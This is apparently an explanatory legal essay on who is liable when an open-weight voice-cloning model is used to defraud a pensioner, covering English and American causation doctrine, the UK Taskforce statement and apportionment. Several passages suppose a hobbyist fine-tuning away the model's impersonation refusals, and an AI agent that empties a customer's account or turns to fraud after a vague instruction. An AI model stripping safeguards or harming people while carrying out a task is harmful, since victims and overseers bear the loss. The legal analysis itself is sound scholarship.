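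The philosopher Joel Feinberg rejected the either-or choice, since people commonly trigger one another's voluntary acts. But the argument can rest on a weaker premise. Someone could accept that the lab influenced the fraudster and still think that the fraud belongs to him in a way that it does not belong to the lab. This supports holding him most responsible. It is less clear that it supports clearing everyone else of responsibility, and that conclusion depends largely on the other two reasons.

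One of them is the freedom to supply useful things without policing strangers. The voice model that deceived the pensioner might also dub a film, or let someone losing their voice to illness keep speaking in it. The lab cannot tell from a download how the new owner intends to use the model. If it had to pay for every fraud, it would need to investigate all its users or withhold the model from all of them, and honest users would bear most of the burden. Under the autonomy doctrine, the lab may assume that other adults will obey the law, as sellers of kitchen knives do.

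This argument is strongest against a rule that would make the lab pay for all misuse. It is weaker against a rule that would make the lab pay only if it had neglected a cheap precaution, such as testing whether an hour's training removes the model's refusals, because such a precaution doesn't require the lab to police strangers. Defenders of the doctrine can reply that nobody knows in advance which precautions a court will later call cheap, so cautious suppliers would still hold back. None of the legal authorities on the doctrine measured how much they would hold back.

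The remaining reason is that liability has to end somewhere. The researchers who published the method, the firm that made the chips and the people whose recorded speech went into the training data all contributed to the lab's model, and each could foresee that someone would use a cloned voice to steal. The victims could be anybody with a telephone, and A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, a law firm's commentary, points out that English courts are very reluctant to find a duty of care owed to such an indeterminate class. The autonomy doctrine lets courts end liability at the last free wrongdoer without asking how much each contributor foresaw.

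However, negligence law already spares contributors who, like the chip maker, were not careless. The doctrine therefore makes a difference only to careless parties, and they cannot defend it by arguing that everybody would be liable without it.

### Moore's seven conditions

The phrase "free, deliberate and informed" is too brief to settle many cases. Michael Moore, whose account of causation in law appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, drew a longer test from tort and criminal law decisions across the English-speaking world. Under this test, a later person's act breaks the causal chain between the defendant's act and the harm if it meets seven conditions. The fraudster's act meets them as follows.

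1. It comes after the defendant's act, so that the later person is not a co-causer of the harm. The fraudster made his call after the lab had released its weights and the hobbyist had published his version.
2. It is causally significant. The call is what made the pensioner hand over the money.
3. The later person acts independently of any motive that the defendant supplied. The fraudster wanted money, and neither the lab nor the hobbyist gave him that desire.
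4. The later person is highly culpable, which usually means that he intended the harm. Recklessness is sometimes enough, but negligence is not. The fraudster intended the loss.
5. The act is voluntary in a narrow bodily sense, so it is not a reflex or something done while asleep or under hypnosis. Nobody makes a telephone fraud in his sleep.
6. Neither threats, natural necessity nor a legal duty compelled the act. Nobody was forcing the fraudster.
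7. The later person is a responsible agent, and not very young, insane or very drunk. He is a sober adult.

So the fraudster's act breaks the chain of causation, and under Moore's conditions neither the lab nor the hobbyist is liable for the £10,000. Small changes to the facts make some of the conditions harder to apply.

The first condition fits open weights better than hosted models. If the lab's servers were converting the fraudster's speech into the grandson's voice during the call, the lab's conduct would overlap with his. He might then look more like a co-causer than an intervener, and Moore reports that each co-causer commonly faces full liability. The lab could answer that its staff had made all their decisions before he opened an account.

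The third condition depends on the difference between a motive and an opportunity. A defendant more plausibly supplies a motive by giving the person a reason to want the harm than by making the fraud easier. If making it easier were enough, few suppliers could rely on the condition, because most tools make some wrong easier. An advertisement promising that the model would fool anyone's grandmother would come closer to supplying a motive than releasing the weights does.

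Recklessness makes the fourth condition uncertain. Suppose a prankster clones the grandson's voice to frighten the pensioner, knows that the pensioner might send money in a panic, and does not care. That is still misuse, but Moore says only that recklessness "sometimes" breaks the chain, so the doctrine protects the lab less when the user is reckless, like the prankster, than when he intends the harm, like the fraudster.

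If a criminal gang held the caller captive and beat him unless he made his calls, the sixth condition would fail and his act would not break the chain of causation. But whoever ran the gang would have acted freely and with intent after the lab's release, so the lab could rely on that person's act instead.

None of the seven conditions concerns how much the defendant foresaw or how careless it was. But Moore also takes from the cases a separate maxim that no harm is too remote if the defendant intended it. Under that maxim, a hobbyist who published the altered model because he wanted pensioners to lose their savings could not easily use the fraudster's choice as a defence, even if the two had never met.

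Moore's list also explains some court decisions that the shorter formula does not. Du Bois-Pedain discusses a police officer who fired at a suspect and killed the person the suspect was using as a human shield. The shot was voluntary and culpable enough to make the officer liable in negligence, but the suspect was still responsible for the death. Similarly, an attacker usually remains responsible when doctors treat the victim's wounds negligently. Under Moore's conditions, the officer's shot does not break the causal chain because of his duty, and the doctors' treatment does not break it because mere negligence is not culpable enough.

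Du Bois-Pedain still thinks the approach is mistaken, and relies on the recent cases of *Wallace* and *Field*, in which the defendant had driven or manipulated the victim towards death. Nobody drove or manipulated the fraudster, so the doctrine could still be right about him even if it fails as a general theory of intervening acts.

### The Taskforce and the knife maker

*Kennedy* was a criminal case, but the pensioner's claim for compensation is a civil one. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's legal statement of July 2026 is the closest thing to an authoritative view of how English civil law would treat such a claim. The statement covers non-deliberate harms, and the lab's part in the fraud is not deliberate, even though the fraudster's is.

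The Taskforce compares an AI developer to a knife manufacturer. According to Freshfields, the reasoning is that the manufacturer presumably knows people could misuse its knives but is not generally liable when a criminal stabs someone, because the criminal's independent decision is likely to break the chain of causation. Similarly, a developer or deployer is unlikely to be liable when a bad actor misuses its AI.

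The Taskforce's position is a softer form of the autonomy doctrine because it allows two exceptions, both quoted in Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*. One is for AI that was "obviously dangerous", which Freshfields explains as AI that also lacked suitable safeguards or controls. The other is for a party that could have prevented the misuse, and should have, but did not. Glanville Williams's principle has neither exception, so responsibility would still pass from a careless supplier of an obviously dangerous thing to the next free wrongdoer.

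The Taskforce adds that the "more general purpose the AI in question, the more extreme the circumstances" must be before liability arises. This is reasonable in one respect, because a model that writes letters, code and recipes has so many uses that its developer can hardly prepare for each. But a more general model may also be capable of more kinds of harm, and under the rule a developer could reduce its exposure to liability by adding abilities to its model without making any of them safer.

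The voice model has a narrow purpose, imitating people, and its most obvious misuse is impersonation, so the lab has less protection than the developer of a general chatbot. But the lab did train the model to refuse impersonation. The argument would then be about whether that safeguard was "suitable" when a hobbyist could remove it with a little further training.

The hobbyist is in a much worse position because he removed the safeguard and offered the result to strangers. If any party in the voice case supplied something obviously dangerous without suitable controls, he did.

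The exception for power to prevent misuse treats hosted and open models very differently. If a lab hosts the model and sees in its logs that one account has cloned thirty strangers' voices in a week, it can close the account, and it may be liable if it does nothing. Once it has released the weights, it cannot stop anyone. The more natural reading of the exception doesn't count the power to withhold the weights, because otherwise every developer would have had the power to prevent every misuse, and the general rule would never apply. On that reading, a developer that publishes the weights gives up its control and also much of its exposure to liability. This creates a strange incentive to publish, unless courts apply the "obviously dangerous" exception strictly to the decision to release.

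The Taskforce thinks that a company that builds an application on a model may be more likely to owe a duty of care if it has previously issued updates to deal with risks. A&O Shearman notes that a company might therefore conclude it is safer to issue none, but doubts that many would, because failing to update could itself be a breach of duty and would make harm more likely.

A&O Shearman also thinks the knife analogy may be weaker than the Taskforce suggests, because misuse of an AI model can have far more serious and widespread consequences. Someone with a knife has to be near the victim, whereas someone with one altered voice model can call thousands of pensioners. But the severity of a harm does not by itself make the criminal's decision any less free. It bears more directly on how careful the developer should have been, which matters only if the developer can still be responsible after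 the criminal's decision.

English judges have shown some willingness to extend the law here. In *Begum v Maran* (2021), which A&O Shearman cites, a shipbroker sold a ship for scrap, knowing that workers would probably break it up in dangerous yards in Bangladesh. The Court of Appeal held that it was at least arguable that the broker had a duty of care because it had created a source of danger. The Taskforce considers it "not impossible" that a developer could be responsible on the same basis if it released AI without suitable safeguards and knew what harm misuse could do, though it expects such cases to be rare.

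According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the Taskforce accepts that a careless party may be liable for a "material contribution" to damage when several careless parties contributed to a single harm and none of their contributions was necessary or sufficient. This more generous approach to factual causation would help the pensioner prove that the lab was a factual cause, but they would still have to show that the fraudster's decision did not break the chain of causation.

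The Taskforce's new statement does not bind courts. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* reports that English judges adopted the Taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts, so this one will probably carry weight too. But it is a prediction by specialists, and English courts have decided few cases about harm from AI.

### When the AI acts by itself

When an AI causes harm by acting autonomously, by contrast, the Taskforce considers it "highly likely" that the developer, the deployer or both would be liable, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. The other factors, which Pinsent Masons quotes, are what the system can do, how autonomous it is, and how much supervision it had or should have had.

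The two presumptions are consistent if both depend on whether a free human wrongdoer came between the developer and the harm. In the voice case one did, and the pensioner can at least in theory sue him. There is no such person when an AI agent empties a customer's account after an ordinary request to tidy up their finances. If the agent's own act broke the chain of causation, perhaps nobody would be liable.

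The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers (APIL) gave the Taskforce a similar warning when it commented on the draft. It agreed that an AI's outputs do not fit the usual categories of intervening act, which are natural events and the acts of other people. But it opposed treating behaviour that a system had learned for itself as a break in the chain of causation, because injured people would have no one to claim from. That objection is sound under the autonomy doctrine, since an AI system lacks the kind of autonomy that makes a person answerable.

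Some frauds fall between the two presumptions. Suppose the fraudster tells an agent to get £10,000 from elderly people, and the agent chooses the pensioner, finds the grandson's video and makes the call. The agent worked out the details, but it was carrying out the wrong he intended, so the rule for misuse seems to apply. If he had told it only to raise £10,000 quickly and had not cared how, the case would be harder to decide. His recklessness might not be enough to break the chain of causation, and a court could reasonably ask why the developer's agent turned to fraud.

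### Knowing helpers

If the last free wrongdoer alone is responsible, a man who sells a gun to someone he knows is about to commit murder seems to bear no responsibility for the murder, a result nobody defends. Supporters of the doctrine answer that he is responsible as an accomplice, and that the law of complicity exists to cover such cases.

Glanville Williams treated complicity as evidence for the doctrine. "Principals cause, accomplices encourage (or otherwise influence) or help," he wrote, in a passage the Lords quoted in *Kennedy*. He thought that someone who caused a crime by urging it would be a principal, and that lawyers had to develop the separate category of accomplice because they did not regard the instigator as a cause.

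Du Bois-Pedain does not accept the inference. She argues that an accomplice's help can be causal in a loose sense while the rules of complicity still specify and limit how far the accomplice answers for the principal's crime. The NESS test supports her, since it counts many helpers as factual causes. Glanville Williams's argument explains why criminal law separates principals from accomplices, but it gives no reason to think that everyone who ought to answer is one or the other.

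Complicity requires a wrong by somebody else. *Causing trouble* points out that injecting oneself with heroin was not a crime in the United Kingdom, so Bosque had committed no offence to which Kennedy could be a party. In a country where drug use is a crime, a supplier on the same facts might be guilty of assisting it, and that could support a manslaughter charge. Fraud is both a crime and a civil wrong, so the voice case does involve a wrong to which others could be a party. Whether the lab or the hobbyist is an accomplice depends on what they knew and wanted.

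### How much must a helper know?

According to Just Security, an online forum on law and security, the standard in US criminal cases involving generative AI requires the accused to take part in the wrong consciously and culpably, not merely to know of it or be passively involved. Two recent unanimous US Supreme Court decisions, both on civil claims against companies, show how demanding that standard is.

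In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Google and Facebook. A federal statute lets victims of terrorism sue anyone who aids and abets an attack by knowingly providing substantial assistance. The family alleged that the companies had known for years that Islamic State used their platforms to recruit and raise money, that their recommendation algorithms had helped it do so, and that they had removed too little of its material.

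The Court rejected the claim. It required conscious, voluntary and culpable participation in the wrong, and the companies had only offered Islamic State the service they offered everyone and then failed to stop the group from using it. The weaker the connection between the help and the particular attack, the more the family had to show that the companies meant to help. The Court worried that a looser standard would make ordinary merchants liable for any misuse of their goods.

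It did leave some room for claims against suppliers who provide routine services in an unusual way or sell especially dangerous goods. Its example was *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), in which a mail-order drug company kept sending a small-town doctor far more morphine than any honest practice could use. The quantities were so abnormal that a jury could infer that the company had joined in his illegal trade.

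The defendants in *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025) were in a position closer to that of an AI developer. Mexico sued American gun manufacturers, alleging that they knowingly supplied dealers who illegally sold guns to traffickers for the drug cartels. A federal statute protects gun makers from most suits over criminal misuse, so Mexico tried to use an exception by arguing that the manufacturers had aided and abetted the dealers' crimes.

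The Court held that Mexico had not plausibly alleged that the manufacturers aided and abetted the dealers' illegal sales. It accepted for the sake of the case that the manufacturers knew some dealers were breaking the law, but Mexico had not identified any particular illegal sale that the manufacturers had assisted. Their failure to impose stricter controls on dealers was not participation in the dealers' crimes. A company that merely knows some bad actors take advantage of its products does not aid and abet them, even if it could take steps to reduce the harm. The Court did not decide whether the dealers' and cartels' acts had broken the chain of proximate cause, because it did not need to.

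A lab that knows only that some users will commit fraud is therefore not an accomplice under these decisions. It knows less than the defendants in either case did. Twitter knew which organisation was using its platform, whereas the lab has never heard of the fraudster. The lab also trained the model to refuse what he wanted, so it is hard to describe the lab as joining in his plan.

Whether the hobbyist is an accomplice depends on why he removed the refusals and how he released the model, which the voice case does not yet specify. If he removed them because he disliked restrictions on software, and put the modified model on an ordinary model hub, he is probably no more an accomplice than a gun manufacturer is. If he posted it on a forum for fraudsters, with advice on which relatives to imitate, a court could infer that he wanted frauds to succeed, even if he did not know who the pensioner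 was.

A deployer with customers can come closest to the position of the morphine company. Suppose a website sells access to the altered model, sees one customer clone thirty voices in a week, and offers him a discount for bulk use. The deployer is then encouraging abnormal use. If it only leaves his account open, a claim of complicity is much harder to make under *Taamneh*, because the Court was unwilling to treat a failure to remove a known wrongdoer as help without a separate duty to act. The UK Taskforce's exception for power to prevent misuse would matter more to that deployer than complicity.

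So the reply about knowing helpers is correct, but it doesn't cover every case. Complicity covers the gun seller who knows of the murder, the hobbyist on the fraudsters' forum and perhaps the deployer with the discount, but not a developer that was merely careless about what strangers would do. Under the strict form of the doctrine, such a developer is neither a principal, because the fraudster's choice replaced its own, nor an accomplice, because it never joined in his plan.

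A defender can reply that this result is intended. The reasons for holding only the wrongdoer responsible are reasons for leaving honest suppliers alone, and a supplier that takes no part in a crime is honest even if it is sometimes careless. The Institute for Law & AI reads existing law in much the same way and regrets it. It expects that courts may treat a bad actor's misuse or alteration of a model as an intervening act, which would let developers escape liability even though they and some deployers have the most control over who obtains powerful systems.

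Whether the pensioner recovers any money depends on whether anyone can find the fraudster. If the fraudster is in another country and has spent the money, a judgment against him is worth nothing, and the pensioner bears the whole loss even if the lab could have prevented it with an afternoon of testing.

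## The view that developers answer for misuse they could foresee

On a rival view, the lab should answer for the loss because it skipped the afternoon of testing. A later wrong does not excuse an earlier party if the danger of that wrong was part of what made the earlier conduct careless. A hotel receptionist who hands a stranger the key to a guest's room is careless because the stranger may be a thief. If the stranger then steals the guest's jewellery, the hotel can hardly defend itself by saying that he acted freely and deliberately.

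On this view, the thief is still responsible for the theft, and the fraudster for the fraud, but their free choices do not relieve anyone else of responsibility. The UK Taskforce's exceptions for obviously dangerous AI and for misuse that a party could and should have prevented are partly in line with this view.

### The American rules

The best-known modern version of the principle is in the third *Restatement of Torts*, in the volume on physical and emotional harm. The drafters replaced the term "proximate cause" with "scope of liability". Open Casebook, a collection of online law textbooks, explains that courts at this stage are deciding whether a defendant should answer for an injury, not whether he caused it. Section 29, quoted in Reynolds and Scales's *New Duty and Causation Analysis* (2010), limits liability to "those harms that result from the risks that made the actor's conduct tortious",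 meaning wrongful under tort law.

This limit, the scope of the risk, explains why it arguably did not matter that the train hit by the falling tree was speeding. Speeding is careless because fast trains are hard to stop and can derail, but it does not make a train more likely to be under a tree when it falls.

*Intervening Wrongdoing in Tort* (Goldberg and Zipursky, 2009) quotes two further sections of the 2005 draft, which deal with later acts. Under section 19, conduct can be careless because it foreseeably combines with someone else's improper conduct or makes that conduct possible. Under section 34, when an independent act or a force of nature also contributed to the harm, the earlier party's liability has the same limit as in section 29, and there is no separate rule for crimes.

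Goldberg and Zipursky illustrate this with a carelessly made car that stalls on a railway crossing. In one version, a train driver with plenty of time to stop runs the car down out of malice. In another, a sinkhole swallows it. Under section 34, the manufacturer escapes liability in both versions because neither event was among the risks that make it careless to sell a car that stalls. Under the autonomy doctrine, the driver's malice alone would clear the manufacturer.

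The principle was not new. According to Open Casebook, a criminal act was not a superseding cause under the second *Restatement* if it was a foreseeable consequence of the defendant's carelessness, or if the defendant's conduct was careless because such an act was likely.

The relevant volume of the third *Restatement* covers physical and emotional harm, so it does not directly govern a claim for £10,000. A court could still apply the principle to fraud, but these sections do not require it to.

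### Keys left in a car, and a stolen cab

Suppose a motorist leaves her keys in the ignition, and a thief takes the car and injures a pedestrian. Whether the injury is within the scope of the risk depends on why leaving the keys was careless. The pedestrian has no claim against the motorist if the only reason is that she might lose her car, but may have a claim if another reason is that car thieves tend to drive dangerously.

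American courts mostly side with the owner of the stolen car. Goldberg and Zipursky note that even the *Restatement*'s drafters acknowledged this. By their count, about twice as many states bar claims against the owner outright as allow them in the typical case. Many other states allow a claim only if the owner ignored a heightened risk of theft.

The principle had more success in the Colorado Supreme Court's *Garcia v. Colorado Cab Company, LLC* (2023). Late on St Patrick's Day in 2014, a drunk passenger, Curt Glinton, argued with his driver over the fare and began to punch him. Jose Garcia, who was waiting for a cab nearby, heard the driver's cries and told Glinton to stop. Glinton attacked Garcia, took the cab and ran him over with it.

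Garcia sued the cab company, which had installed neither a partition nor cameras in the cab. The jury awarded him $1,605,000 and attributed 45 per cent of the fault to the company and 55 per cent to Glinton.

An appeal court divided the seven-minute incident into three crimes: the assault on the driver, the theft of the cab and its use as a weapon. It held that the company could have foreseen the assault but not the other two, which were therefore superseding causes. The Colorado Supreme Court restored the verdict. It held that a jury could reasonably see a single attack that escalated within minutes, and that the company needed to foresee only that some injury was likely, not exactly how it would happen.

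The company's safety manual counted against it because it advised drivers on how to handle "the homicidal passenger", as did its general manager's acceptance that a hijacked taxi could kill or injure pedestrians. The court considered this foreseeability test consistent with the *Restatement*'s scope of the risk. It gave the example of a rescuer struck by lightning while putting out a house fire. Whoever carelessly started the fire would generally not be liable for that injury.

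*Garcia* supports the pensioner's case, though the cab company was much closer to the crime than the lab was. The company had sent a driver out at night among drunk strangers, and Glinton used its cab minutes after the fight began. The lab had no dealings with the hobbyist or the fraudster.

### Feinberg on expectable acts

This view has a philosophical basis in Joel Feinberg's belief that people commonly trigger one another's voluntary acts. *Novus Actus and Beyond* quotes his principle that the more "expectable" a human act is, "whether voluntary or not", the less likely it is to break the causal connection.

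Feinberg did not define "expectable", but du Bois-Pedain infers from his examples that it covers two kinds of reaction. One is what people generally do in such a situation. The other may be unusual, but the first person expected it because of something he knew about the second.

Feinberg also compared influencing someone to pulling a trigger. If a slight, commonplace stimulus is enough to make a man act, his own character explains most of what he did, and the act looks like his alone. If it takes a very strong stimulus to make him do what he would otherwise have resisted, the act belongs partly to whoever supplied the stimulus.

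These ideas lead to different results in the voice case. The fraudster needed almost no prompting, since the lab only released a tool that most people use honestly. The comparison with a trigger therefore implies that the fraud is his own. But if a hundred thousand people download the model, some of them will almost certainly steal with it, so voice fraud by somebody is highly predictable.

Feinberg's principle therefore favours the pensioner only if a court considers all the users together. That seems reasonable, because the lab released the model to everybody at once and had to consider what everybody might do with it. But the near-certainty that somebody will commit fraud doesn't show that the lab moved this man to do it, only that the lab had a reason to take precautions. Du Bois-Pedain uses a similar idea to explain why courts care about foresight: the foreseeable results of an act are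 among a person's reasons not to do it.

### Blaue, Wallace and Field

Du Bois-Pedain uses three English criminal cases to show that Hart and Honoré's formula, "free, deliberate and informed", can fit court decisions poorly. In *Blaue*, a wounded victim refused a blood transfusion on religious grounds and died. The refusal was carefully considered, but the court held that it did not break the causal chain between the attack and the death.

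In *Wallace*, a woman poured acid over a former lover while he slept, intending to disfigure him so badly that nobody else would want him. After six months in a coma, he lived in constant pain and needed full-time nursing. When doctors ruled out any improvement, he moved to Belgium and asked for euthanasia, which is lawful there under certain conditions. Doctors there confirmed that he was of sound mind and his request was voluntary and well considered, then gave him a lethal injection.

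The victim's decision looks free, deliberate and informed, and so does the doctors'. The trial judge dismissed the murder charge for roughly that reason, but the Court of Appeal sent it to a jury. Du Bois-Pedain thinks Feinberg's account explains why the chain of causation was unbroken. The victim had tried to stay alive as long as he had any hope, and only the harm his attacker had caused could lead him to choose death.

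In *Field*, the defendant persuaded an older man of his affection, became a beneficiary of his will and secretly drugged him for months to make him think he was losing his mind. He then encouraged the man to drink a lot of whisky, and the alcohol, combined with a sedative, killed him. The Court of Appeal upheld the murder conviction, reasoning that the victim's decision to drink was uninformed because he did not know that the defendant wanted him dead. Du Bois-Pedain objects that the man knew he was drinking whisky. In her view, the months of manipulation explain the defendant's responsibility better than any gap in the victim's knowledge.

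Defenders of the formula can reasonably reply that Glanville Williams's doctrine already makes an exception for pressure or stress the defendant caused, which covers the wound in *Blaue* and the suffering in *Wallace*. *Field* involved deception, which the Lords in *Kennedy* listed as an exception. The Belgian doctors were under no pressure, but they were carrying out a lawful procedure at the patient's request and were not exploiting the situation for their own ends.

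Defenders can also point to the outcome of *Wallace*. The Court of Appeal told the judge to ask the jury whether the victim's suicide had been reasonably foreseeable at the time of the attack. The jury did not find that the attacker had caused the death, and convicted her only of causing grievous bodily harm with intent. So the foreseeability test did not produce the result that du Bois-Pedain considers obviously right.

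Under this reply, though, a decision that doctors have examined and found voluntary may still not count as "free", so a court must judge how much pressure the defendant's conduct put on the victim. That is very close to Feinberg's question about the trigger.

### The voice lab

Under this view, the pensioner must first show that the lab was careless. Suppose an afternoon of testing would have led the lab to replace refusals that take an hour to remove with ones that take a week. Releasing the model without that test was careless because people would remove the refusals and use the model to impersonate others. The hobbyist and the fraudster did just that, so neither man's act relieves the lab of responsibility.

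The lab's efforts to train the model to refuse impersonation, like the cab company's manual, would be evidence that it foresaw the danger. A lab that built a voice-cloning model and never thought of impersonation would look worse, though it may seem unfair to use a precaution against the party that took it.

The limit also protects the lab. Suppose the lab's only carelessness was leaving the home addresses of the people who supplied the training recordings in a file published with the weights. Suppose also that the hobbyist first heard of the model from news reports about the leak. The carelessness would be a factual cause of the fraud, but it was wrong because it exposed those people to unwelcome visitors, so the pensioner's loss would be outside the scope of the risk.

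### "Some fraud", "voice fraud" and "this fraud"

So far the lab's position looks bad, but that depends on how one describes what it had to foresee.

The lab could certainly foresee some fraud, as the pensioner's lawyers might argue, but that description is too broad because it includes fraud unrelated to the model's weak refusals to impersonate real people. For example, a swindler might use the model to voice an invented stockbroker in a fake advertisement.

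If careless parties had to foresee the exact crime, hardly any would ever answer for a crime committed by someone else. The lab's lawyers might argue for that standard, because nobody could have predicted that a stranger would use a hobbyist's altered copy to telephone a particular pensioner in the voice of the pensioner's grandson. But nobody could have predicted exactly what Glinton did with the cab either.

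*Voice fraud* lies between the two and suits the case best, given the scope of the risk. One should describe the harm in the terms somebody would have used beforehand to explain why the conduct was careless. That person would have said that criminals would imitate people their victims trusted. This explanation involves real people's voices and misplaced trust, but no particular grandson, so it covers the pensioner's loss and excludes the fake stockbroker.

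This method does not settle every case. Suppose the fraudster used the grandson's voice to persuade the pensioner to open the front door, then came in and beat them. The beating is outside the risk if the risk was that criminals would use false voices to obtain money, but probably within it if the risk was that they would use false voices to exploit trust. Both descriptions fairly explain why weak refusals are careless.

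The judges in *Garcia* had the same difficulty. Those who divided the attack into three crimes found for the company on the injuries from the cab, and those who saw one escalating attack found for Garcia. The Colorado Supreme Court could "see no principled way" to say that the company should have anticipated minor harm but not severe harm. That suggests the risk should be described fairly broadly, although the court ruled only that a reasonable jury could describe it that way.

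### Which description should courts use?

Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, recommends different levels of description at different stages of an American negligence claim. In most state courts, a judge considers foreseeability when deciding whether the defendant owed the victim a duty of care. A jury then considers it twice, when deciding whether the defendant was careless and whether the harm was too remote.

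In some states, such as New York, judges examine the specific facts of a case at the duty stage. A developer can then argue that nobody could have anticipated the exact failure, and the claim may end before a jury hears it. Abungu would have these judges instead treat as foreseeable any personal injury that results from the "misuse, misalignment, or malfunction" of an autonomous agent. (Misalignment means that a system behaves in ways that conflict with human intentions.) Juries would still examine the details at later stages, where a developer could show that it had been careful or that the particular harm was unforeseeable.

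Abungu mainly argues that developers choose to build opaque, autonomous systems because these perform better, and should not benefit from the resulting unpredictability. This is persuasive when an agent does something its developers did not expect, but weaker for misuse. The voice model did what its user wanted, and the lab could not predict what that user would do with it.

The proposal would not help the pensioner in any case, because Abungu limits it to personal injury caused by highly autonomous agents. Personal injury here includes harm to mental well-being but not purely financial loss. The proposal might apply if an agent had made the call and the shock had put the pensioner in hospital.

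It also leaves open which description a jury should use for remoteness. Abungu reports that the legal scholar Gabriel Weil wants courts to use a broad description at that stage too, and to hold developers liable if they could reasonably have anticipated the general risk. Maarten Herbosch also thinks a foreseeable category of harm is enough. Abungu considers the existing approach fair to both sides, but it still allows a claim to fail because the harm came about through an unexpected chain of events. A developer's lawyers would surely argue that the hobbyist and the fraudster formed such a chain.

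### Robust and brittle safeguards

*Operational Agency* shifts attention to how well a developer built its safeguards, and away from what it could foresee. Courts would examine a system's goals, its ability to predict harm and its safety features as evidence of the developer's purpose, foresight and care. If a user deliberately gets around "robust and reasonable" safeguards, a court can treat this as an unforeseeable intervening act, and the developer is not liable for the result. If the safeguards were "brittle", meaning easy to get around when better ones were feasible, the developer may share liability even if the user was malicious.

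The defence is limited because product makers must also design against reasonably foreseeable misuse. The article cites *LeBouef v. Goodyear*, in which a court held a tyre manufacturer liable for a high-speed crash. The manufacturer could have foreseen that someone would fit tyres rated for 85 miles per hour to a sports car and drive faster than that.

The proposal gives courts something definite to examine, such as internal test reports and the system's logs. But "unforeseeable" seems the wrong word for misuse by a user who defeats good safeguards, because every developer knows that people will try to do so and that some will succeed. The better reason for clearing the developer is that it took reasonable care. If it did, it was not negligent, and a court need not call the user's act a superseding cause.

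The proposal also assumes that reasonable safeguards are robust, which may be false for open-weight models. If an hour's training would remove even the best refusals anyone knows how to build, the lab's refusals could be reasonable and still brittle. Under the proposal's definition, safeguards are unreasonable only when better ones were feasible, so the pensioner would have to argue that releasing the weights was itself careless.

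### When every misuse is foreseeable

The abilities that let a general-purpose model help with letters, code and research also let it help with threats, computer viruses and fraud. Developers test for these misuses and publish what they find, so they can foresee them. If foreseeing a kind of misuse made a developer responsible for it, the developer of a popular chatbot would be responsible for nearly every crime committed with its help.

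Goldberg and Zipursky make a similar objection to the *Restatement*. They argue that, under its sections, a website that hosts personal advertisements could be liable when one user robs another. A woman could also be liable if she agrees to meet a date at a bar that her violent former boyfriend sometimes visits, and he turns up and beats her date. They say the drafters were recommending a rule while claiming to describe one.

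Many court decisions support critics of the view that developers answer for misuse they could foresee. In 1999 a federal appeals court dismissed a claim against a fertiliser manufacturer after terrorists bombed the claimant's buildings, although people know that fertiliser can be made into explosives. Courts have also rejected claims against mobile phone companies for crashes that distracted drivers caused. New York's highest court refused in 2001 to hold gun makers liable for negligent marketing.

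Goldberg and Zipursky accept that earlier parties are sometimes liable, but on narrower grounds. For example, someone who lends a car to a driver she knows is incompetent may be liable, because she can still decide who uses it. In most states that have considered the question, selling the car outright does not create this kind of liability, whatever the seller knew about the buyer. Releasing a model's weights is more like selling a car than lending one.

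Supporters of the *Restatement* can reply that a foreseeable crime leads to liability only if the defendant failed to take reasonable care. Under Section 19, conduct can be careless because of what it allows others to do, but it is not always careless. A developer that took every reasonable precaution is not negligent, even if it knew that some users would commit crimes.

One common way to judge reasonable care, which *Operational Agency* adopts, comes from the American judge Learned Hand. A party is careless if it omits a precaution whose burden, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

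B < P × L

Suppose stronger refusals would have cost the lab £200,000 and prevented fifty frauds of £10,000 each. The lab was careless to omit them, because they would have prevented losses of £500,000. If hobbyists would soon have broken the stronger refusals too, so that they prevented only five frauds, they would have prevented losses of only £50,000. The lab was then not careless, even though the frauds were just as foreseeable.

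The reply therefore defeats only the extreme form of the objection. If a developer is careless about misuse in general, for example by releasing a chatbot with no safeguards, almost any crime a user commits with it will be within the scope of the risk. Section 29 then does little to limit the developer's liability, which depends almost entirely on what counts as reasonable care.

Foreseeability is already part of that question through P, so a developer that can foresee more misuse may have to take more precautions. And since reasonable care is usually a question for a jury, a careful developer may have to go through a trial to prove it was careful. Under the autonomy doctrine, a judge could dismiss the same claim at the start. Goldberg and Zipursky report that the drafters wanted to stop judges from taking such questions away from juries, but they say nobody had systematically studied whether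 judges were doing so improperly.

The calculation is hardest for open-weight models. If an hour of training can remove any refusals, withholding the model was the only precaution that would reliably have protected the pensioner. B would then include everything honest users would have lost without the model, and a jury would have to estimate the value of that loss.

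## The view that responsibility should be divided into shares

A jury that finds a developer careless still has to decide how much the developer owes. Supporters of apportionment would have the jury divide the fault among the developer, the hobbyist who fine-tuned the model and the fraudster who used it, as the jury in *Garcia* divided it between the cab company and the man who stole the cab. They think courts waste effort deciding whether the fraudster's choice relieved those who acted before him of responsibility, and should ask how much each party contributed to the harm.

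*Comparative fault* is the legal term for dividing damages according to each party's fault. The division might be justified because the parties caused the loss to different extents, which the court measures, or because each party caused the whole loss and the court is only dividing the damages fairly. The choice between these justifications matters most when one party cannot pay.

### Can one cause contribute more than another?

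Michael Moore, who drew up the seven conditions for an intervening act, also argues that causation is *scalar*, meaning that it comes in degrees. If a man bleeds to death from two blows, and one made him lose more blood than the other, it seems natural to call that blow more of a cause of his death.

In his 2009 book *Causation and Responsibility*, Moore finds the same idea in legal practice. In strict product liability cases, which do not depend on fault, some courts openly compare the product's defect with the user's misuse as causes of the injury. In other cases, Moore says, courts make such comparisons less openly, when they divide a harm into parts or compare the parties' fault.

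The evidence from product misuse is the strongest, because a careful manufacturer has no fault for a court to compare with the user's. In *Daly v. General Motors* (1978), the California Supreme Court allowed juries to weigh a driver's carelessness against a defect in his car. Justice Jefferson objected that the two had no common measure, and likened the task to adding a quart of milk to a metal bar three feet long. Comparing causes instead of faults would at least let juries measure both sides in the same terms.

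The evidence from divided harms is weaker. If the fraudster had taken £6,000 in a call that used the lab's model and £4,000 in a later call that used a rival's, a court could hold each developer liable for the loss from the call that used its model. But these would be two losses with different causes, so the court would not need to treat one cause of a single loss as larger than another. Legal practice also shows only how lawyers think about causation, and they could be wrong.

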